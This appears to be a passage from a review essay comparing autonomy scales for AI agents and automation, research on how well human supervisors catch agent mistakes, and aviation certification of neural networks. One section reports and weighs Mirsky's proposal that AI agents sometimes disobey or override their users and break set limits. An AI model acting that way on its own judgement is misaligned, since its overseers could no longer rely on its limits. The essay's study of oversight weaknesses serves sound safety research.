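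The proposed test partly measures capability, which the scale is supposed to leave out. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without any user, and it counts as Level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent passes. One agent could fail the first round because it makes mistakes, and another because it stops to ask permission. Both might then pass with approvals and be rated Level 4, even though only the second agent's developer had chosen to involve the user.

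The "user" in this scheme can also be another AI agent. A Level 4 certificate would show that consequential actions need the user's approval, but it wouldn't guarantee that the approval comes from a person.

### What an organisation permits

A company that installs an agent may want to allow it less autonomy than its developer did. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil grade this permission on five Allowed Autonomy Levels, based on how much of the organisation the agent's actions can affect and whether people can undo them.

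| Level | The person's part | Scope | Consequence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for each task | One task | The person corrects it directly |
| A2, "instructions on" | Asks for advice and carries out every action | Decision support | Bad advice may lead to a bad decision |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | A workflow | Unwanted action, limited by supervision and reversibility |
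| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance | A system | Possibly irreversible, and usually due to a flaw in the goals or limits |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | The organisation | A failure of governance, with no routine way to undo it |

Reviewers first grade the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest level they may permit. If the risk is too high at that level, they lower it until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the agent needs a new design.

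ExxonMobil used the method on two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its agents each rate C3, but together they can pursue a broad goal like this, so the whole system rates C4. The company limits it to A3 because a badly managed repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other system advises engineers who have about 20,000 oil-field reports to review each year. It rates C3, and the company permits only A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

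These examples show that a company can apply the two scales and get different answers for different risks, but not that doing so reduces accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to examine how consistently different teams assign the levels.

Reversibility is also harder to judge than the table suggests. At A3 an agent may act without approval if people can reverse the action or limit the damage in some other way. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commit (a saved change to shared code) as reversible and a command to a chemical process as irreversible. They also describe their data system's repairs as reversible, but warn that a repair can corrupt data elsewhere. Undoing the repair wouldn't necessarily undo a decision somebody had already made using the corrupted data.

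### When the machine has to ask for help

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the autonomy levels for cars to artificial agents in general. A Level 0 machine repeats fixed motions. A Level 1 agent supports a person, as a grammar checker does, and a Level 2 agent handles a well-defined job such as vacuuming a room. A Level 3 agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back. A Level 4 agent works alone continuously within set limits, and people can override it. A Level 5 agent has no such limits.

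Mirsky's example of Level 3 is a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. The robot has to detect the blood, recognise that the job is no longer routine stitching, and call early enough for the surgeon to act. If it doesn't detect the blood, it will carry on stitching without calling the surgeon. The car with a learned fog detector had the same weakness.

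The other scales have a similar step. The drone operator at EASA's 3A relies on an alert. At A4, people are available for problems that reach them but don't watch each action. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent at their approver level can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Above this step, people no longer have the independent chance to notice mistakes that watching gave them, and they may hear about only the mistakes the machine detects. Engineers could add a separate rule-based alarm, but it would cover only the conditions they thought of.

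Mirsky also wants some handovers to go the other way. A guide dog will refuse an order to cross the road in front of a car, and Mirsky argues that artificial teammates should sometimes disobey too. Mirsky proposes a five-step procedure from earlier work with Stone. The agent keeps a standing goal, such as the person's safety, and works out what the person wants now. It infers how the person plans to get it and checks the plan against both goals. If there is a conflict, the agent can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the person.

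At Level 3 this could mean taking control from a person for a limited time. At Level 4 it could mean breaking a limit, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. That might save lives, but the robot would be much harder to approve, because if it may cross the fence whenever it judges the reason good enough, an inspector can no longer rely on the fence and has to assess the robot's judgement about fires. Such behaviour also conflicts with EASA's Level 2, which gives the person the last word.

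### One coding agent on four scales

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to repair faults in its online shop. A programmer describes a fault and then does other work. The agent finds the cause, edits a separate copy of the code and runs the tests. It asks for help if it needs a password or can't make the tests pass. The programmer then reviews the change and decides whether it goes into the live shop.

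The table lines up EASA's levels, the user roles of Feng and colleagues, the permissions of Zheng and colleagues, and Mirsky's levels. The entries in each row correspond only roughly.

| What the person does | Aviation level | User's role | Permission | Mirsky's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work with information or advice | 1A, 1B | Operator | A1, A2 | 1 |
| Shares the work and can step in at any point | 2A, 2B | Collaborator | A3 | 2 |
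| Answers or approves when the system asks | No close match | Consultant, approver | A3 | 3 |
| Can stop or override it but normally takes no part | 3A | Observer | A4 | 4 |
| Takes no part while it runs | 3B | No match | A5 | 5 |
| **Role in the coding example** | **2A** | **Approver** | **A3** | **3** |

The aviation grade is the least obvious. EASA tells applicants to grade the high-level task that the person and the system perform together, because splitting it into small functions can push the grade too high. If that task is to change the live shop, the programmer still controls it, and 2A fits better than 3A. The agent looks like a 3A system if we consider only the hour in which it edits code unattended.

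Suppose the company changes one setting, so that repairs go live automatically once they pass the tests. The programmer hears about a repair only if an alarm goes off because of trouble in the shop. The model and its tools stay the same, but the aviation grade rises from 2A to 3A. Mirsky's grade might stay at 3, since the agent still hands over the faults it can't fix. The user is still an approver if the agent asks for passwords.

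The permission could be A3 or A4. Restoring the old code takes minutes, which favors A3, but it doesn't refund customers whom the shop has charged twice, which favors A4. A manager who looked only at the user's role could miss that the company no longer checks the result before the public sees it.

### Are levels worth keeping?

The coding agent's grade depended on which part of its work was considered. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, made this objection to levels in general in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). A complex system performs several functions at once, and people may control some of them while a computer handles others. A surveillance drone might stabilize itself, follow a route that an operator can change, and leave an analyst to choose what to photograph. The division can also shift during a mission. Such a system is at several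 levels at once, and a single number doesn't show the differences between its functions. The board recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels and instead consider how to divide the work between people and computers at each stage of a mission and each rank of command.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that autonomy has more than one dimension even for a single function. A machine can be self-sufficient (able to manage without help) and self-directed (free from outside control). A machine with a lot of freedom and little ability is dangerous, while restricting a capable machine too tightly wastes its ability. They also argued that automating a function gives people new work in coordinating with the machine, rather than simply removing the function from their work.

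In *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) questioned whether levels help designers. They argued that levels had not proved a good guide to how well people and machines perform together in complex workplaces, and suggested that the field consider dropping them.

Their paper was part of an exchange that the automation researcher David Kaber had opened the same year. Kaber accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that the existing frameworks describe automation better than they predict its effects and rest on assumptions that need testing, but wanted to improve them with better measurements rather than discard them. Mica Endsley defended levels more firmly in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). Designers have to decide how much of each function to automate, whatever they call that decision, and Endsley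 argued that research had shown it affects how well people follow what is happening and recover when the automation fails.

Endsley's argument is a good reason to keep asking how much the machine does. It is a weaker defence of a single grade for a whole system, because designers have to decide how much the machine does for each function. Settling her disagreement with Jamieson and Skraaning about performance depends on experiments with people who supervise automation, not on how the levels are defined.

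More recent scales address some of the objections. Zheng and colleagues grade capability and permission separately, and these are close to Bradshaw and colleagues' two dimensions. Differences between moments matter less to EASA. It acknowledges that automation levels can change during a flight, but it uses a fixed AI level, based on the most that the system can do, to help determine which of the concept paper's objectives the applicant must meet. A regulator needs some fixed category for that purpose. The drawback is that a system with 3A authority for only the last minute of a flight still counts as 3A.

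A level is useful as an upper limit on what a system may do in a named task, but the limit can differ between tasks, and a single grade for the whole system can hide those differences. For example, a company could let its coding agent edit a separate copy of the code without approval, require approval before a repair goes live, and deny it access to customer records. "A3" would be a fair grade for that arrangement, but it would also be fair for one in which the agent could delete customer records after a single click of approval.

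## Can people do the supervising that the middle levels assign to them?

In the online shop, the programmer's review is the last check before a repair reaches customers. Pilots at EASA's Level 2A and drivers at SAE's Level 2 similarly watch for mistakes while the machine does much of the work. These levels depend on people noticing the mistakes. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people do so in cockpits and control rooms, and researchers have begun to test whether people who oversee AI agents do.

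### When the automation breaks down

In 2014 Onnasch and others pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of work, or if it took on a later stage. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels help designers, but they accept that the criteria for choosing the experiments were reasonable.

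Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and others ranked the systems in each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

| Result | Average agreement with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
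| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance when a person suddenly had to take over. The evidence that it reduces workload is weaker. In six of twelve experiments, people felt less loaded with more automation, but in two they felt more loaded.

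The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared a system for analysing information with one that also helped to choose the action. The agreement was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. On EASA's scale, this boundary lies between 1A and 2A, so the problem may start below the levels at which people become supervisors. Onnasch and others suggest that people stay aware of what is going on when they choose actions themselves, and lose that awareness when the machine chooses.

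The −0.90 should be treated with caution. It seems to come from only two experiments, because the other four give no figure for work after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally that complex workplaces behave unpredictably, so nobody can deduce from experiments like these how a control-room crew will perform. That is a good reason not to use the numbers as predictions for a particular aircraft, but less of a reason to doubt the direction of the effect, since five of the nine experiments that measured work after a breakdown found that more automation made it worse.

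In the pooled results, Onnasch and others also found no safe medium degree of automation, and they concluded that each step up seems to add some risk. Some earlier researchers had suggested that a medium degree would give most of the benefit without the harm.

### Why watching is hard

Part of the problem is loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A pilot flying an approach by hand knows about the crosswind from correcting for it, while a pilot watching an autopilot has to work it out from the instruments, perhaps just when the autopilot disconnects.

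Complacency builds more slowly. People have little reason to keep checking a machine that has been right for months. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then handing the job over once it seemed reliable. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when the system makes a rare mistake. Some interviewees knew they had stopped checking, while others realised only after something went wrong.

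Loss of skill takes longer still. Bainbridge argued in the 1980s that automation takes away the routine practice people need to step in when it fails. One of the interviewees complained of rusty coding skills after leaving all the coding to AI. That is only an anecdote, and most laboratory experiments are too short to show the effects of years of lost practice. Any remedy has to take the time scale into account, because an alarm may bring back a pilot's attention within seconds but can't restore the ability to land by hand.

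Driving research shows the first of these effects. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did other tasks were less aware of the situation than they would have been driving manually. This was true of both highly automated driving and adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance. Drivers are more tempted to do other tasks in a highly automated car because they can look away from the road, which they still have to watch when using cruise control.

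Findings are less consistent for partial automation, where the driver must keep supervising. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

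A driver's glances and workload suggest how ready they are to take over, but don't show how many seconds they need to do so. That time matters most at SAE's Level 3, where the car has to request a takeover early enough for the driver to look up, understand the traffic and steer.

### What an approval rate shows

AI agents leave detailed records of what their supervisors do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which then asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks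 a question or is stopped.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance and experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise, but their role has shifted from something like the approver's towards the observer's. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a dangerous action. People who disliked working this way may also have left before their 750th session, which would make experience look more influential than it is.

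Less intervention can mean that an agent has improved and needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It is more worrying that people are less involved in complex tasks. In Anthropic's data from other developers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67% on complex ones. Claude made those classifications without access to any review that happened later.

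People approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates may mean that people approve out of habit, as Anthropic believes, but the rates alone can't establish that. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 and a bored reviewer who rejects 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97%, but the bored reviewer will catch only about one dangerous request.

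Comparing these decisions with users' decisions about plans is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so people do push back on questions they care about and can judge. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and single commands doesn't measure how well they guard against danger.

The record of approval is sometimes ambiguous. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people oversaw an agent on websites built to manipulate their visitors. Letting the playback continue counted as approval and skipping counted as disagreement, so a person who had stopped paying attention would have been recorded as approving everything.

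### Planting mistakes on purpose

To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

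These figures come from a company that was explaining why it would stop asking for permission by default. The testers also worked in a test environment on projects that weren't their own, so they risked less than a programmer working with their company's data. Real users may well do better, but they would have to do several times better before their approval counted as a strong safeguard.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment closer to the programmer's job in the online shop. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent on six Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks, made a mistake that caused the automatic checks to fail on two, and made a mistake that the checks missed on two. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

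Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. So asking the shop's programmer "are you sure?" would add little protection. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

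*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, so they have to supervise it while it works. The coding experiment supports the claim about reviewing output. But Anthropic's testers saw each command before it ran and still let most of the dangerous ones through, which is evidence against relying on supervision during the work.

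Office errands may be easier to judge than code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject each action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The last group wrote rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence.

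| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that saw every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Part of the group with rules joined after random assignment ended, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

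Not every approval here was a mistake. For example, most people in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The coding experiment has a clearer standard, because the code either met the written requirements or didn't.

### What might help

Better alerts help people notice the problems that the machine detects, but they can't flag the mistakes it misses. In the coding experiment, participants readily noticed faulty code when a failed check pointed to it, but they were more vigilant only briefly afterward. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

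Clearer displays have a mixed record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they reviewed the usual long list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The added confidence could do harm if it leads people to check less the next time.

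Another proposal is to ask people only about consequential actions, so that they can give those more attention. Yan's experiment is a rough test of this. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people and only three of the eleven necessary ones, which is about as good as a filter could be. People still blocked slightly fewer of the seven than the group that saw every action. The session was short, so it is weak evidence about someone who faces hundreds of requests a day, and Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests piled up. But they caught only about 17% even near the start. If that figure is typical, reviewers who received fewer requests would still provide poor protection.

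The agent can also stop and ask when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code's rate of clarifying questions more than doubles between the simplest tasks and the hardest, where its questions outnumber people's interruptions. The company admits that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Nobody tested this by planting errors, so the result shows only that the agent asks more often when the work is harder.

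Some evidence suggests that training can help supervisors, depending on what they learn. In the coding experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that supervisors need to know the work itself, but they may lose that knowledge by handing the work over. However, the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill.

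Showing people their own failures might help too. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice. In the older research, some trainers deliberately exposed operators to an automation failure before they relied on the system. None of the 18 pooled experiments did this, so the worse performance after breakdowns might be partly avoidable.

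The most drastic remedy is to skip the levels that depend on a passive monitor. Developers can do this if autonomy is a design choice, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues. They could go down a level, where the machine advises and the person chooses each action. Onnasch and others recommend keeping people involved in decisions wherever taking over after a failure is a serious concern. However, the evidence for drawing the line there is thin, and keeping people involved makes routine work slower or worse.

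They could also go up a level and stop counting the person as a safeguard, which requires an automatic guard good enough to replace that person. Anthropic made this choice for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026, after its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those reviewers will see fewer routine commands, so they will have less practice when a dangerous one arrives.

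## What evidence does a certifier ask for at each level?

If supervisors miss many of a machine's mistakes, the evidence engineers can provide before it enters service matters more. Civil aviation has the most detailed rules on what evidence they should provide for a learned component. Regulators first ask how bad a failure would be, as they would for any other equipment.

### Five levels of rigour

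Safety engineers list the ways an aircraft function could fail and classify the effect of each. The worst effect sets the development assurance level (DAL) of the parts that could cause it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) matches five levels to five classes of failure. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more evidence at each higher level.

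| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to change its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as death or serious injury for a few people | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
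| E | No effect on safety | No requirement |

The last column concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. For the earlier rule that an aircraft's landing gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, Level C requires only one test that triggers the rule. Level B also requires a test in which the rule doesn't apply. Level A requires engineers to show that altitude and speed can each change the result alone, which takes three tests: high and slow, low and fast, and low and slow.

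From Level C upwards, engineers must also trace each piece of code to a detailed requirement, and from there to something the aircraft needs. They can then find code that no requirement calls for, as well as use coverage to find code that no test has run. DO-178C has 26 objectives at Level D and 71 at Level A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of the work.

Neither check works on a neural network. A large network may have thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the FAA notes that nobody can trace them to higher-level requirements. Engineers can trace the code that does the arithmetic, but only back to the definition of the network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage fails because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can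 reach 100%. One photograph of a runway would give the landing network full coverage without showing what it does with a photograph of a taxiway.

The problem with trained networks is that they lack a written specification, not that they behave randomly. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs.

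DO-178C drops both requirements at Level D, so that is by far the easiest level at which to introduce a network. However, getting a network approved at Level D does not address the hardest part of Level C.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA asks for learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements and handles inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets objectives for each part and includes a case on visual landing guidance, prepared with the company Daedalean. The landing network from earlier sections would go through roughly these steps.

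Engineers first define the operating domain, once for the whole system and again for the network. The system's domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways in good visibility. The network's domain needs finer detail, such as the possible angles of the sun, the width of the runway in pixels, and how often each value occurs. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, developed a procedure for deriving the network's domain from the system's, because EASA sets the objective without specifying a method. They also warn that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole system, while EASA uses it only for the learned part.

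The network's domain then determines what data the engineers need. They write requirements for the data's accuracy, completeness and labelling, then collect the data and check it against them. They divide it into separate sets for training, for adjusting the model during training, and for the final tests. If pictures from the same landing ended up in both the training and test sets, the network would look better than it is.

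Before training, the engineers record the type of model, the learning algorithm, the measure of error that training will reduce, and the performance they expect. Afterwards, they must show they can reproduce the training process. They must also qualify the training software if they want its reliability to count as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to depend on that software as little as possible and concentrate on the finished network.

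Engineers next test how well the network generalises, or performs on inputs it has not seen. EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network may do in service than in testing. Good bounds are hard to get because showing that an error rate is low takes many trials. If a network's true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a dangerous error, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

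For large aircraft, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. If the network's errors alone could cause such a failure, engineers would need about three billion error-free hours of testing. For a major failure, the target is one in 100,000 hours, which would require about 300,000 error-free hours. The trials must also be independent and representative of real flights. A camera may take thousands of pictures during one approach, but they all show the same runway in the same weather, so they provide much less evidence than pictures of thousands of different approaches. Engineers can combine testing with mathematical analysis to get tighter bounds, and EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to do so.

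A network can perform well on average and still be fragile. Engineers therefore check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and that the network works in adverse conditions. For the landing network, they might blur a picture slightly to see whether the estimated runway position moves, and then test the network with rain on the lens.

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft. The conversion may round the weights or remove some of them. EASA asks engineers to assess how these changes affect the network and to repeat the tests on the converted version. The approval doesn't automatically carry over if they later change the hardware.

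The system has to monitor the network in service. EASA asks for checks that inputs stay within the network's domain, that outputs stay within set limits, and that the network's confidence is high enough. The developer records the results, along with other data from service, and uses them to see whether the safety margin is shrinking.

EASA concedes that engineers may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to complete all of this. In that case, they can add protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. The added protection may make up for gaps in learning assurance or in explaining the network's outputs, but not for an incomplete safety assessment.

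### What rises with each level

EASA uses two grades to decide which objectives apply: the AI level, from 1A to 2B in Issue 02, and the assurance level.

Some objectives apply from AI level 1A upwards, and others begin at 1B, 2A or 2B. For each assurance level, the table also shows whether an objective is optional, required, or required with independence. An applicant can therefore face more objectives if the system does more of the crew's work, and stricter ones if an error would do more harm.

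Before approval, the applicant must consider whether learning assurance and explanation leave so much risk that the network needs extra protection. EASA expects this to be more likely at a higher AI level, or when the network has a larger part in critical functions. Two networks with the same test results could therefore need different protection. Any experience from service also counts.

EASA notes that even an application at 1A could be safety-critical. If the landing network shows the pilots their position in thick fog, its AI level is 1A, but a wrong position could destroy the aircraft if they have no other way to find the runway. A virtual co-pilot that shares the planning of the cabin lighting might be at 2B, although its errors could hardly hurt anyone.

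At first, EASA will accept learned components only if none of their parts is at DAL A or B, because experience is limited and applicants lack methods for the most difficult objectives. This excludes the display in fog, even though it has the lowest AI level. In conventional designs, two independent parts that back each other up can sometimes each be developed to a lower assurance level than the whole function requires. EASA does not allow this common reduction for parts inside a learned component.

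Issue 02 is guidance. In November 2025, EASA followed it with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents safety-related systems from learning continuously. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

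The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper covers Level 3 and, according to EASA, adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. Issue 02 had already said that Level 3 would probably need more objectives. That seems reasonable, since a system without an attentive operator has to handle any failure the operator would have dealt with.

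### The standard that should fill in the methods

Regulators rely on industry standards for much of the detail. DO-178C came from an international committee, and both EASA and the FAA accept it. The planned equivalent for learned components is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due six months later.

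The draft standard covers components that engineers train on labelled examples before deployment and then leave unchanged. The required work depends on the effect of a failure. The safety assessment comes first, and applicants can't use the standard if the resulting level is above C. A second issue should cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on even initial guidance for Levels A and B.

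The draft differs from EASA's guidance in several ways. Issue 02 has separate objectives for learning without labels, which the draft leaves out. Both allow aircraft components up to DAL C, but air traffic control software has its own scales. On those scales, the draft includes the levels that EASA's table lists alongside DAL C, while Issue 02 initially excludes them. A company could therefore follow the finished standard for an air traffic system and still fall outside what EASA has said it will accept. The standard also leaves out human factors and information security, which EASA's framework includes.

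According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support the European rules, and the latest delay makes that more likely. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the network they finally install.

### The American approach

The FAA started later than EASA, and its roadmap sets out principles instead of a list of objectives. The agency plans to use existing rules where they are adequate and to settle new problems one project at a time.

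The FAA separates learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI stays fixed in service, and each retrained version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI changes while it operates, so nobody can approve every version. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and suggests it may need new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification.

For learned AI, the FAA plans to begin with less critical functions and move up as experience grows. It also wants to use the safety continuum, the range of risks that society accepts in different kinds of flying. People expect far more safety from a scheduled airliner than from an experimental aircraft or a small drone. For small drones, the roadmap suggests that Level D may be enough even for systems whose failure could mean loss of control. A Level D network might therefore help to fly a small drone, although it could do little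 more than advise on an airliner. Regulators could learn much more about networks that control aircraft from drones than from advisory tools on airliners.

The roadmap has no separate scale for the role left to people. It treats problems between pilots and automation as human factors problems, unless the use of AI adds something new. It also rejects the idea of AI as a copilot, while EASA's guidance includes a virtual copilot. This is partly a difference in wording, but the FAA fears that describing a machine as a colleague would blur the designer's responsibility and lead pilots to expect the kinds of mistakes a person would make.

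In meetings with industry, the FAA has described what it wants to know about a finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. The applicant would turn these into requirements and show that the installed network meets them. EASA also asks for tests of the installed network, so the two agencies differ in emphasis, but the difference would matter to a developer with an excellent network and poor records of its development.

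The overarching properties are a more general attempt to move attention from the process to the product. NASA's Michael Holloway helped to develop them with regulators and companies in the late 2010s. They replace a long list of activities with three claims about any system:

- Intent: the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete.
- Correctness: the system does what the description requires under foreseeable conditions.
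- Innocuity: anything in the system that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The overarching properties let an applicant support the claims with any convincing evidence, so a neural network doesn't fail just because nobody can trace its weights. But intent still requires a complete description, which may be as impossible to write for a runway as for a pedestrian. For innocuity, engineers would need to find behaviour that nobody wanted, and they can't identify part of a network as surplus the way they can with a few lines of code. The properties make it clear when convincing evidence is missing.

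### What regulators have approved so far

The clearest American case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial, at DAL D, because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document it uses to settle new certification questions. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing procedures can certify machine learning. They have inside knowledge, since Cofer works for Collins. However, an approved issue paper settles only the method for showing compliance,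 and the equipment still needs an approval based on that method.

EASA has been using special conditions and similar case-by-case documents for its first applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues still wrote that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. Both could be right, because a regulator can approve one product under special conditions before it has a general process.

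The FAA says that developers used a form of machine learning to create the risk models behind ACAS X, the newest family of collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. In flight, ACAS X looks up its advice in data that engineers calculated in advance, so no neural network has to interpret the situation. Any learning took place during development, as at usage level B1 on the industrial scale.

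Those data take up a lot of memory, so researchers have tried compressing them with neural networks. Networks alone lose some of the information. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. This is possible because engineers can compare the network's output with the original data.

The Collins network has the same advantage, since engineers can compare its recommendations with those of the older algorithm. Issue 02 has special objectives for networks that copy an existing algorithm, which require developers to establish how accurate the original is and to deal with any uncertainty the copy adds. People can label runway pictures for the landing network, but no existing calculation gives the right answer for every possible picture. The Collins case is therefore good evidence that a regulator can handle a network that copies a known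 function at DAL D, but weak evidence about networks that interpret images.

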